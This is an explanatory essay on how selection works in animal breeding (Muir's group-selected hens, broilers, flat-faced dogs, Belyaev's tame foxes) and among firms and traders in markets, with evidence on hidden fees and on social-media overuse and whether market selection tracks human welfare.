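
The selection differential, S, is the chosen parents' average minus the whole population's average. The response, R, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from the additive effects of genes. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* derives the formula R = h²S from the slope of the line relating offspring to the average of their two parents.

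Macmillan's *Predicting the Response to Selection* describes a herd that averages 80 litres of milk, in which the farmer breeds only from cows that average 120. The selection differential, S, is 40 litres. If heritability is 0.3 and the bulls are equally good, the next generation should average 80 + (0.3 × 40), or 92 litres. In the Price equation, the selection term is +40 and the transmission term is −28, because much of the parents' advantage came from things calves don't inherit, such as good feed.

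*The 'algebra of evolution'* points out that the formula assumes the trait itself causes the differences in reproduction. This assumption is reasonable on a farm, where the farmer uses milk records to pick the parents. In the wild, a large bird may have many chicks only because plenty of food made it both large and fertile.

Selection on one trait also changes any other trait that shares genes with it. The formula for several traits, which *Climate change and timing of avian breeding and migration* attributes to Lande, gives the change in the second trait as

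genetic covariance of the two traits × S/V

where V is the variance of the selected trait. Suppose V is 400 for milk, and milk has a genetic covariance of 0.6 with the number of udder infections a cow gets each year. Each generation then adds 0.6 × 40/400, or 0.06 infections per cow, even if the farmer never looks at udders. According to *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding*, theories about breeding for such "linked characters" emerged in the 1930s. Knowing about them hasn't prevented the harm. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, report that dairy cattle are still getting genetically worse in their metabolic, reproductive, claw and leg health.

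### Muir's hens

Hens in a crowded cage peck each other, sometimes to death. Egg producers limit the deaths by dimming the lights and trimming the birds' beaks, which is painful. William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, tried to breed hens whose beaks didn't need trimming.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir housed the daughters of each father together, nine to a cage, and left their beaks intact. He then bred from a whole family or rejected it, depending on how well the group survived and laid eggs.

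| Hens in group cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Survival time roughly doubled, while the daily laying rate of living hens rose by less than a third. Unselected hens that lived alone had a death rate of 9.1%, so by generation 6 living in a group no longer seemed to add any deaths. But the table compares hens from different years, so something besides their genes may have changed.

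A popular account of this work, given by the biologist David Sloan Wilson in his introduction to an interview with Muir, Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), includes a second experiment. In it, Muir bred the best layer from each cage and produced a strain of killer hens. Muir's answers in the interview don't fit this story. He explains that egg companies couldn't pick the best layer in a group cage, because nobody could tell which hen had laid which egg, so they tested hens in single cages.

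The real comparison used a commercial line, Dekalb XL, which its breeders had kept selecting in this way for 20 years after Muir took his original stock from it. Muir, Cheng and Croney report how these hens compared with the group-selected line and an unselected control line. In single cages, the commercial hens laid the most eggs. In cages of 12, with intact beaks and full light, the group-selected hens laid the most. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of the group-selected hens in these cages had died, compared with 54% of the control hens and 89% of the commercial hens. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* says that deaths from aggression and related behaviour in the commercial line rose about tenfold over the 20 years. A rise that large is hard to reconcile with the death of more than half the hens in the control line.

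A hen that lives alone can't improve her laying record by bullying. If selection made the commercial hens more dangerous, it must have acted through a correlated trait, perhaps a general competitiveness that goes with high output. Chance changes in a single line could also have contributed.

Craig and Muir (1996) observed the same three lines in a companion study. In cages of 12, the group-selected hens fought least and the commercial hens most. But the group-selected hens were usually no less fearful than the controls. In staged contests between pairs of birds, group-selected hens were no more peaceful than control hens, and group-selected males were more aggressive than control males. Muir had bred hens that got along in the cage where he measured them but were not gentler in general.

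### Selection between and within groups

The Price equation can be split to show why choosing cages and choosing hens have such different results. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, explains the split. If all groups are the same size and offspring match their parents, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(W/w̄, Z) + E[Cov(w/w̄, z) within each group]

Here z and w are an individual's trait and fitness, Z and W are the averages for its group, and w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. The first term is selection between groups, which is negative if groups with more of the trait leave fewer offspring per member. The second term is selection within groups, averaged over all groups.

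In a hypothetical flock, hens live four to a cage. A peaceful hen among peaceful cage mates lays 200 eggs. Being aggressive adds 20 eggs to a hen's own total and subtracts 30 from the total of each of her three cage mates. Half the cages contain one aggressive hen and average 182.5 eggs per hen. The other half contain three and average 147.5. In every cage, an aggressive hen lays 50 more eggs than a peaceful one. The variable z is 1 for an aggressive hen and 0 for a peaceful one, so its average across all hens starts at 0.5.

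| Which hens breed | Change from selection between cages | Change from selection within cages | Aggressive hens in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, in proportion to their eggs | −0.027 | +0.057 | 53% |
| The best layer in each cage | 0 | +0.50 | 100% |
| All hens in the better cages | −0.25 | 0 | 25% |

In the first row, peaceful cages do better but aggression still spreads, as defection did in the earlier example of cooperators and defectors. In the second, a breeder who wants more eggs gets fewer, because four aggressive hens lay only 130 each. The third row is Muir's method, in which all the hens in a chosen cage breed equally, so a hen gains nothing by outdoing her cage mates. Gardner argues that groups will look designed for their own success only if something almost abolishes selection within them. An animal's body starts as a single cell, which removes much of the selection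 among its cells.

Selecting individuals doesn't always backfire. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) adds a hen's genetic effect on her own survival to her effect on the survival of each cage mate. The same sum for egg numbers in the imaginary cages gives an aggressive hen a total effect of 20 − (3 × 30), or −70. The result of selection depends on how the two effects are correlated. In one crossbred population, hens with genes for surviving longer tended to shorten their cage mates' lives. If the cage mates were unrelated, a standard round of selection on individuals would be expected to cut average survival by 8.1 days, while selecting whole groups would add 10.5. In a purebred population without this conflict, both methods would add nearly ten days.

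Relatedness matters too, as Hamilton's rule predicts. In *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013), the researchers selected Japanese quail for body weight, and counted a bird that died early as weighing nothing. They used the same criterion and statistical method for two populations, which differed only in whether the birds shared cages with half-siblings or with unrelated birds. Weight rose ten times as fast in the family cages (1.30 grams per round of selection, compared with 0.13), and fewer birds died (6.6% compared with 8.5%).

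These gains have been harder to get on commercial farms. Ellen and colleagues describe a breeding company's trial in which hens selected for their relatives' survival outlived unselected hens by 13 days in the first generation and 19 in the sixth, but died 12 days sooner in the fifth. Peaceful animals may also do badly among less peaceful ones. In the Prosocial World interview, Muir recalls that a pig company's new owners discarded its group-selected lines because ordinary pigs beat them up when farmers mixed the two.

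### Broilers and flat-faced dogs

Decades of selection for growth have made broilers, the chickens bred for meat, much heavier. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta raised a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older strain weighed 0.9 kg and the newer one 4.2 kg. Selection for growth has also made it harder for the birds to walk. In 2008, Toby Knowles and colleagues at the University of Bristol published a survey of 51,000 British broilers, in which 27.6% walked poorly at about 40 days old and 3.3% could hardly walk. Housing and feeding also affected how well they walked, so genes don't account for the whole figure.

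Farmers slaughter most broilers at about six weeks, but the parents have to live long enough to breed. If the parents ate as much as they wanted, they would become obese, and many would die early or lay poorly. Farmers therefore ration their food severely while they are growing, which leaves them chronically hungry. Without this rationing, the appetite that makes the offspring profitable would reduce even the parents' fitness.

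Dog breeders selected pugs and bulldogs for their appearance. A shortened skull holds nearly as much soft tissue as a normal one, and the excess can block the airway. In 2022, the Royal Veterinary College reported that pugs' odds of being diagnosed with the resulting breathing disorder were about 54 times those of other dogs. In 2024, Kirsten McMillan and colleagues at the charity Dogs Trust analysed records of more than 580,000 British dogs and found a median lifespan of 11.2 years for flat-faced breeds, compared with 12.8 for breeds with medium-length muzzles. Differences in body size and care may explain part of that gap.

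These dogs nevertheless have high fitness, because people want them and help them reproduce. In a British survey published in 2010, vets delivered more than 80% of bulldog and French bulldog litters by caesarean. In 2022, the French bulldog became the most commonly registered breed in the United States. Owners may not notice the harm to their dogs. In a small study at the Royal Veterinary College, 18 of the 31 owners whose dogs had the breathing disorder said their dog had no breathing problem.

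### The Siberian foxes

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms for tameness. His team tested how each young fox reacted to people. According to Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment for decades, the team usually bred from no more than a fifth of the females and a twentieth of the males. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were in the tamest class, which sought out people and licked them as dogs do. After 40 years, the share had risen to 70–80%.

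Trut also reported floppy ears, curled tails and white patches, and many biologists concluded that selection for tameness alone produces the typical look of domestic animals. Kathryn Lord, Greger Larson and colleagues challenged this in 2019, pointing out that the foxes' ancestors came from Canadian fur farms, where breeders had selected them for decades and some already had white patches. In Trut's own figures, white patches on the head occurred in about 12% of the tame foxes and under 1% of other farm foxes, but floppy ears were rare in both, at 0.23% and 0.17%. Trut and colleagues replied that the Canadian foxes had not been tame in the way hers were. Lord and Larson's criticism weakens the claim about appearance much more than the claim that selection changed behaviour.

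The tame foxes probably fared better around people too. After 12 generations, their stress hormone levels were little more than half those of unselected foxes. The hormone evidence matters because an animal can look calm while it is stressed. Muir, Cheng and Croney cite a comparison of two strains of chickens in which the docile birds' heart rates took longer to return to normal after a scare than those of the flighty birds, so the docile birds may have been too frightened to move.

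### Who benefits from the breeder's choice

Artificial selection favours whatever the breeder measures and rewards. For the foxes, that was close to something that made their lives better. For broilers, it was cheap meat, which benefits the people who sell and eat it. The commercial hens' breeders wanted eggs, but they measured laying in single cages. In group cages, their hens died more often and laid fewer eggs than Muir's. Selecting on that measure served neither the hens nor the farmers who kept them in groups without trimming their beaks.

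A breeder who cares about the animals can choose differently. Since 2019, Britain's Kennel Club has offered a breathing test for pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs, so that breeders can avoid using badly affected dogs. But better tools don't make breeders care about welfare. Muir, Cheng and Croney report that DNA tests let a company select chicks at hatching, which shortened each generation from two years to about six months. One purebred bird can have 550,000 commercial descendants, so a careless choice now affects more animals sooner.

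Even Muir's criterion covered only part of what matters to a hen. His birds lived longer and had better feathers, but a conventional American cage gives each hen less space than a sheet of letter paper and nowhere to nest or dust-bathe. Muir, Cheng and Croney consider whether breeders should go further and produce hens that don't dust-bathe. They object that such a hen might still want to, and would lose a defence against parasites. They also warn that a hen's ability to cope with a harsh cage doesn't justify keeping her in one.

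## Selection among firms

Some of a town's bakeries grow and others close because customers, lenders and owners each make their own choices. Nobody decides which bakeries will still be open in ten years, the way a breeder decides which hens reproduce. Lewontin's three conditions hold for firms if firms differ, the differences affect how fast they grow, and those differences carry over to whatever grows out of them.

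### What varies, what is copied and what counts as success

Firms differ in their products, costs and routines. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), used "routine" to mean a firm's regular way of doing something, such as setting prices or maintaining machines. They gave routines the role that genes have in biology. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had already matched imitation with heredity, innovation with mutation, and positive profits with selection. In his account, a firm that copies a successful rival badly may innovate by accident, and other firms copy the new feature if it is profitable.

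Routines also spread when a chain opens a new branch or employees leave to start their own companies. The economist Steven Klepper found that early American car makers founded by people from leading firms tended to outlast other newcomers.

None of these channels is as reliable as DNA. In a randomized trial that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2013, consultants taught Indian weaving plants basic management practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Nine years after the trial, the plants had dropped about half of the practices. Many practices had spread to other plants with the same owners, but few to other firms. A restaurant that depends on one brilliant chef is even harder to copy. A second branch may inherit only the menu, so Okasha's requirement excludes firms of this kind.

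Profit pays for growth, but a more profitable firm does not always grow faster. Take two firms of equal size, one earning 10% a year on its capital and the other 6%. If both reinvest everything, the first has 68% of their combined capital after 20 years. If the first firm's owners instead withdraw half of its profits, it grows at 5% a year and its share after 20 years is only 45%. A firm's equivalent of fitness is its expected growth, including its chance of surviving, which depends on both the size of its profits and what owners and lenders do with them.

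### Maximizing profit without trying to

Alchian wanted to explain how economists could predict what firms do when the firms are too uncertain to know what would maximize their profits. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, where only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveller planned a route. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of the paper, Alchian came to see uncertainty as fundamental through his work on military systems at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

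The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully says he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than their competitors and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour even though no firm has adjusted.

Firms can survive without being good at business. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would remain after a thousand years. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have been lucky, and we can't tell without knowing how many firms started.

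Milton Friedman (1953) went further and argued that economists can assume firms act as if they maximized profit. Whatever determines a firm's behaviour, even habit or chance, the firm prospers if that behaviour happens to match what a well-informed profit maximizer would do, and otherwise loses resources. Friedman gave little weight to businessmen's own accounts of how they make decisions, which he compared to octogenarians' explanations of their long lives.

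Alchian's argument doesn't support a claim this strong. Firms survive by making some profit, which requires being better than their actual competitors, not every conceivable one. "As in a race, the award goes to the relatively fastest," he wrote, even if all the runners loaf. The economist Stephen Enke replied in 1951 that intense competition leaves only firms close to the best possible. That is plausible where some firm has tried a practice close to the best, but selection can't spread a practice that no firm has adopted.

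### Winter's objections

Winter pointed out in 1964 that Friedman had treated habit and chance as interchangeable. If a firm behaves profitably by chance this year and chooses at random again next year, giving it more capital doesn't make profitable behaviour more common. Selection works only if firms' habits persist and profitable firms expand, which some owners don't want to do.

Nelson and Winter added that the most profitable routine in one market may not be the most profitable in another. An airline with old, cheap planes can beat one with new, efficient planes when fuel is cheap, but lose to it when fuel is expensive. If selection eliminates the efficient airline while fuel is cheap, it won't be there when prices rise. Nelson and Winter did build a model in which profit maximizers take over, but they held prices fixed and gave every firm access to the same technology.

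In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) model firms that can grow only by reinvesting their earnings, in markets where prices respond to output. Under reasonable conditions, firms that maximize profit drive out those that don't, as Friedman expected. But when firms with one technology do well, they expand, their extra output lowers the price of what they sell, and firms with a different technology become more profitable. If prices respond strongly enough, the economy can keep cycling or fluctuating chaotically. Capital is then repeatedly in the wrong firms, and it would be possible to make some people better off without making anyone worse off. Even perfect selection for profit maximizers therefore doesn't guarantee an efficient economy.

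Another problem is that when profits are uncertain, the policy with the highest expected value for owners is not the one most likely to keep a firm alive. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of this research, describes a proof of this by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner. Owners who want the most value take out dividends once the firm's reserves reach a certain level. Suppose three bad years in a row would exhaust those reserves, one good year would restore them, and each year has a 20% chance of being bad. The firm will eventually go bankrupt, after about 155 years on average. A firm that hoarded its earnings could last longer but be worth less to its owners.

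### When markets select accurate traders

Friedman's argument also has a version for investors, in which those who forecast badly lose money to those who forecast well until prices reflect only good forecasts. This version allows exact results. Suppose that every trader saves the same fraction of his wealth and spreads it over the possible outcomes in proportion to how likely he thinks they are. After each outcome,

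new share of wealth = old share × (trader's probability for that outcome)/(wealth-weighted average of all traders' probabilities)

This is the formula for a type's share of a population, with wealth in place of numbers.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 60% each day, and two equally rich traders bet on it, one believing 60% and the other 50%. Over 100 days, 60 of them rainy, the accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's grows by a factor of 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5. The accurate trader then has 88% of the money, and the market's implied chance of rain has moved from 55% to almost 59%.

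Patience can outweigh accuracy. If the accurate trader saves 95% of his wealth each day and the mistaken one saves 98%, the accurate trader ends the same 100 days with a third as much as his rival. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved that in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event, a trader's survival depends on his patience and his beliefs, and not on his attitude to risk. Among equally patient traders, those who learn the truth drive out those who don't. Blume and Easley later showed that the conditions for survival in this research are necessary but not sufficient.

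The result can fail in incomplete markets, and real markets are incomplete because nobody can insure against every turn in a career or an industry. If some investors are too optimistic about an asset, they may bid up its price so far that a rational investor prefers to spend more now and save less. That choice is right for him, but it shrinks his share of wealth and increases the optimists' share. Such investors can also keep unprofitable firms in business by continuing to fund them.

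Accurate traders don't always produce the most accurate prices either. Massari points out in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* that when a market selects the single best forecaster, traders' errors no longer cancel out. In the rain example, two equally rich traders who believe 50% and 70% together produce the correct price of 60%. But 50% is slightly less wrong by the logarithmic measure that determines how fast wealth grows, so that trader eventually owns nearly everything and the price settles at 50%.

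The mistaken traders in these models are people, and selection works by impoverishing them. In a complete market, they willingly bet away their future consumption because they are sure the outcomes in which they lose won't happen. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to rank markets by welfare when people's beliefs differ, and describes circumstances in which restrictions such as borrowing limits are desirable. Such limits can make prices less accurate but keep people from ruining themselves.

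### How strong the selection is

Evidence from real firms suggests that selection matters but eliminates inefficient firms slowly. According to work by Chad Syverson, in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th.

Eric Bartelsman, John Haltiwanger and Stefano Scarpetta (2013) measured how far workers are concentrated in the more productive firms. If two equally large firms produce 10 and 20 units per worker, average output per worker is 15, but if the better firm employs three quarters of the workers, the average is 17.5. In American manufacturing, this concentration made productivity about 50% higher than it would be if size and productivity were unrelated. The gain was 20–30% in Western Europe and close to zero in formerly communist countries at the start of their transition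 to markets. Size can also make firms more productive, so selection may not account for the whole gain. But the gain in the formerly communist countries grew after central planning ended, which is good evidence that competition moves resources towards productive firms.

Selection among firms sometimes accounts for most of an industry's productivity growth. Lucia Foster, Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all the growth in labour productivity in American retailing in the 1990s came from new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed.

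These studies mostly measure productivity as revenue for a given amount of inputs, which mixes efficiency with price. Suppose two bakeries use the same flour and labour. One bakes 100 loaves and sells them at $2 each, and the other bakes 80 and sells them at $3 each. The second counts as more productive because its revenue is $240 rather than $200, although it makes fewer loaves from the same inputs.

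In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) separated physical efficiency from revenue productivity. To compare physical quantities, they chose 11 products that differ little between makers, including white bread, roasted coffee, ready-mixed concrete, cardboard boxes and ice. Their data covered more than 17,000 plant records from five American manufacturing censuses between 1977 and 1997. Physically efficient plants charged lower prices (a correlation of −0.54), while plants with high revenue productivity charged slightly higher ones (0.16). Earlier studies had therefore mixed two opposing influences, efficiency and price, and underestimated both.

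Foster and colleagues observed selection on profitability, which depends on more than efficiency. Efficient plants were less likely to close, but so were plants facing strong demand, meaning that they could sell more than others at a given price. A plant one standard deviation above average in demand was about five percentage points less likely to close before the next census, compared with about one point for efficiency. New plants were at least as efficient as old ones and charged less, but had far fewer customers. Strong demand can come from better bread or friendlier service, but also from being the only concrete plant within fifty miles.

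Selection on productivity also seems to have weakened. Productive firms still tend to grow faster, but by a smaller margin than before. Ryan Decker and colleagues (2020) found that differences in productivity between American businesses had grown since the 1980s, but that employment responded less to them. In the Price equation's terms, the variance rose while the slope flattened. Filippo Biondi and colleagues also found a weaker response in 19 European countries after 2000, but the shocks to productivity there had become less varied.

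### Where firms differ from organisms

Mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, whereas managers can look ahead. Alchian compared trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but can't find the top of the mound because it would first have to go down. A company can choose to go down first, for example by losing money for ten years while it develops a vaccine. On the whole, foresight helps people because it lets firms aim at a known need. But it also lets managers see the gains from secretly agreeing to raise prices.

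Copying between unrelated firms can similarly spread both good and bad practices, since a method of hiding fees from customers is no harder to imitate than a method of reducing defects. When a better practice spreads by copying, it does so without bankruptcies, which harm people even though they don't kill them. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the 1980s were still earning about 25% less than expected some six years later. Useful copying can be slow, though, as the Indian weaving plants show.

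Law has no close counterpart in nature. It can make fraud unprofitable or charge firms for pollution, which brings what helps a firm grow closer to what people want. A legislature can also impose the same rule on every competitor at once. But firms lobby legislatures, and a rule that keeps out new competitors can be worth more to them than a better product.

A firm can absorb another through a merger without having outperformed it. Bruce Blonigen and Justin Pierce (2016) found that mergers and acquisitions in American manufacturing raised the margin of price over cost, with little sign of greater productivity. In the drug industry, Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma (2021) estimated that 5–7% of acquisitions served to shut down a future competitor's project. The average result is discouraging for customers, although some mergers rescue good products from badly run companies.

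Friedman acknowledged that outside money can keep a losing firm alive. Japanese banks kept many such firms alive after the crash of the early 1990s. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap (2008) estimated that a decade later, about 30% of listed firms in the sectors they studied survived on subsidized credit. Healthy firms in the industries with the most such borrowers invested less and hired fewer people. A rescue can still be justified when a failure would spread, for example when one bank's collapse threatens the deposits of people who never dealt with it. The welfare case for the rescue then depends on the harm to those people, which the bank's own losses don't measure.

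Unlike an animal, a firm also has no experiences, so what raises its fitness can improve or worsen only the lives of its customers, workers, owners and neighbours. Profit is a firm's fitness to the extent that owners reinvest it and lenders respond to it. A bakery that adds $10,000 to its profits can grow equally fast whether the money came from a better oven or a cheaper way to dump its waste. How closely profit follows human welfare is therefore an empirical question, and the answer can differ between industries.

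## Whether consumer choice makes market selection track human welfare

A bakery has to close if nobody buys its bread, so customers select firms much as breeders select animals. The comparison favours markets because customers choose for their own benefit and the welfare at stake is largely theirs, whereas poultry breeders selected birds for the breeders' profit. Customers also know things that no planner could, such as whether they like rye or whether today's loaf was stale, and they can shop elsewhere tomorrow.

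Suppose a loaf costs $2 to make and sells for $3, and a customer would pay up to $5 for it. She gains $2 and the baker gains $1. A better baker makes a loaf that also costs $2 but is worth $6 to her, and charges $3.50. She now gains $2.50 and he earns $1.50, so he attracts more customers and has more money to expand. This can happen even if neither baker cares about her. If most sales are like this, the firms that benefit customers most grow fastest, and the covariance between a firm's growth and its benefit to customers is positive.

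### The first welfare theorem

In 1951, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu separately proved a general form of the first welfare theorem, which states that a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem has demanding conditions. No buyer or seller can be large enough to influence prices, and everything people care about, including clean air, must have a price. Buyers must know what they are getting, choose what they prefer and always want a little more of something.

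The proof starts by supposing that a rearrangement made one person better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, that person's new goods must cost more than they could afford, or they would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their old ones, or they could have bought something equally good for less and spent the difference on something else they wanted. The new goods are therefore worth more in total than the old ones. But firms that maximize profit were already producing the most valuable output possible at those prices, so the rearrangement is impossible.

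An efficient outcome can still be terrible. If one person owned all the food and wanted to keep it all, it would be efficient to let everyone else starve, because feeding them would make the owner worse off. The theorem also counts people as better off whenever they get what they prefer, so a hedonist would need separate evidence that getting it makes them feel better. And the theorem applies only to a market in equilibrium, but selection among firms can leave an economy cycling instead of settling into equilibrium, as in Blume and Easley's model.

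### How much of the gain reaches buyers

The best evidence for the optimists concerns innovation. The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators since the Second World War had kept about 2.2% of the surplus from innovation (its value to society above the cost of producing it), or $2.20 for every $100 of benefit (Cafe Hayek, *What a Bargain!*, 2004). In Nordhaus's model, innovators capture about 7% of the gain at first and lose roughly a fifth of that share each year as competitors catch up. He suggested that people innovate for so little partly because they are too optimistic about their chances. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

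Nordhaus measured innovation by productivity growth, some of which came from publicly funded research, and his estimate of the surplus doesn't subtract damage such as pollution. The small share that innovators keep also weakens the link between how much a firm's invention benefits society and how fast the firm grows. A firm that keeps 2% of the value of an invention worth $100 million to society earns $2 million, while a firm that keeps 30% of one worth $10 million earns $3 million and can grow faster.

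Higher incomes seem to make people more satisfied. Matthew Killingsworth (2021) asked 33,391 employed Americans how they felt at random moments, and found that average wellbeing rose by about the same amount with each doubling of income. A later reanalysis with Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found that among the unhappiest 15–20% of people, happiness stopped rising at about $100,000 a year. Richer people might be happier for other reasons, but Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) found that Swedish lottery players who won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than other players, and that the difference showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effect on satisfaction was small, and the effect on happiness was smaller.

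The evidence for whole countries is more disputed. Richard Easterlin pointed out in 1974 that Americans had become much richer since the Second World War but didn't report being happier. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) found that satisfaction tends to rise with national income, while Easterlin maintains that the relationship disappears over long periods. In China, consumption per person at least quadrupled between 1990 and 2010, but life satisfaction fell for about the first decade and then only partly recovered. Easterlin and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to unemployment and the loss of social protection. Competition for rank could also explain why people gain more satisfaction from a raise of their own than from growth that raises everyone's income.

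### Harm to third parties

Customers have little reason to punish a firm for harming somebody else. A power station that spends money on filters has higher costs than one that doesn't, and its customers get the same electricity. In 2011, Nicholas Muller, Robert Mendelsohn and Nordhaus estimated that air pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused about $53 billion of damage a year, mostly through early deaths. This was roughly twice the value the stations added to the economy, though the ratio depends heavily on how much a life is valued. People may still have been better off with the electricity, since many buyers would have paid more for it. But the stations would have polluted less if they had had to pay for the damage.

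More competition can make this problem worse. New York State requires emissions tests for cars, and private garages do the testing. Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Garages that failed a car were also more likely to lose the customer. The garages were competing to give drivers what they wanted, even though this harmed everyone who breathed the air.

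### Hidden prices

Hidden fees can survive competition if honest rivals can't win customers by exposing them. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, shows how this can happen. Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide. Half the guests don't think about extras such as parking and the minibar, and the hotel makes $40 from each of them on these extras. The other half avoid the extras at a cost of $5, for instance by shopping beforehand. Competition drives the price of the room down to $80, because the hotel earns an average of $20 per guest from extras. Unwary guests pay $120 in total and careful guests pay $85.

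If an honest hotel charges $100 with no extras and warns travellers about its rivals' fees, a traveller who understands the warning will go to a rival, avoid the extras and pay $85. The warning therefore costs the honest hotel money and sends customers to its rivals. As a result, hidden fees survive even though every hotel makes zero profit, and careless guests subsidize careful ones.

In a 2015 experiment on its American users, the ticket resale site StubHub showed some users the full price from the start and others the fees only at checkout. According to Tom Blake and colleagues (2021), the users who saw the fees late spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to buy. StubHub had previously shown everyone full prices, but after the experiment it moved the fees to checkout for all its users.

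### Products people use more than they want

An ad-funded app earns more the longer people use it, whether or not they are glad afterwards. People may use it longer because it has become more enjoyable or harder to put down. Both changes raise revenue, so selection for revenue doesn't distinguish between them.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had a randomly chosen group of people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm election. They watched more television alone but also spent more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarized political views, and their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment, they continued to use Facebook less and valued it less, which suggests that the price people ask for giving up a product can overstate how much it benefits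 them.

People who say they want to use an app less may not mean it, so a later experiment gave people the means to act on that wish. For *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, some participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut, and they reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which is evidence that use is habit-forming.

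Other participants could set daily time limits for each app, starting the next day. 89% set limits without being paid to, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they simply enjoyed scrolling.

Using these results in a model of habit and temptation, Allcott and colleagues estimated that people would use the apps 31% less if they had no problems with self-control. This is nearly twice the reduction that the limits produced, so the estimate depends on the model being right. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. The payments raised wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration. The limits had a smaller effect, which could have been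 due to chance.

Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform benefits Americans by between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. On those figures, people overuse these platforms but still benefit from them on balance. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements early in the pandemic, before short videos took over many feeds, so the loss today could be quite different.

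### Products people use because others do

Estimates of a platform's benefit usually come from asking how much money someone would need to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. This method can count a harm as a benefit. Suppose a student's wellbeing, valued in dollars, is 0 if TikTok doesn't exist, −$30 if her friends use it and she doesn't, and −$10 if they all use it. Once her friends have joined, she would pay up to $20 to join them, and the usual measure records a gain of $20. But TikTok has left her $10 worse off, and she would pay up to that much to get rid of it. If the company makes staying off feel worse, at −$40, she will pay up to $30 to join, even though the product has not improved.

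Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate a social media account for four weeks, alone or together with others. The students had a reason to answer truthfully because they knew their answers could determine a real offer. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results.

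| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To users, if others keep using it | $55 | $47 |
| To users, if the researchers also ask other students to deactivate | $39 | $37 |
| To users, compared with everyone in the study at their university deactivating | −$24 | −$6 |
| The same comparison, with nonusers included | −$43 | −$9 |

The average user wanted to be paid to quit alone but would have paid to have everyone quit together, which is the same structure as the earlier example of cooperators and defectors. Among nonusers, 83% would have paid something to remove TikTok from their campus and 56% to remove Instagram. When users who wished a platform didn't exist were asked why they kept using it, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned the fear of missing out. As a check, the researchers asked about a maps app, and only 5% of students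 preferred a world without it.

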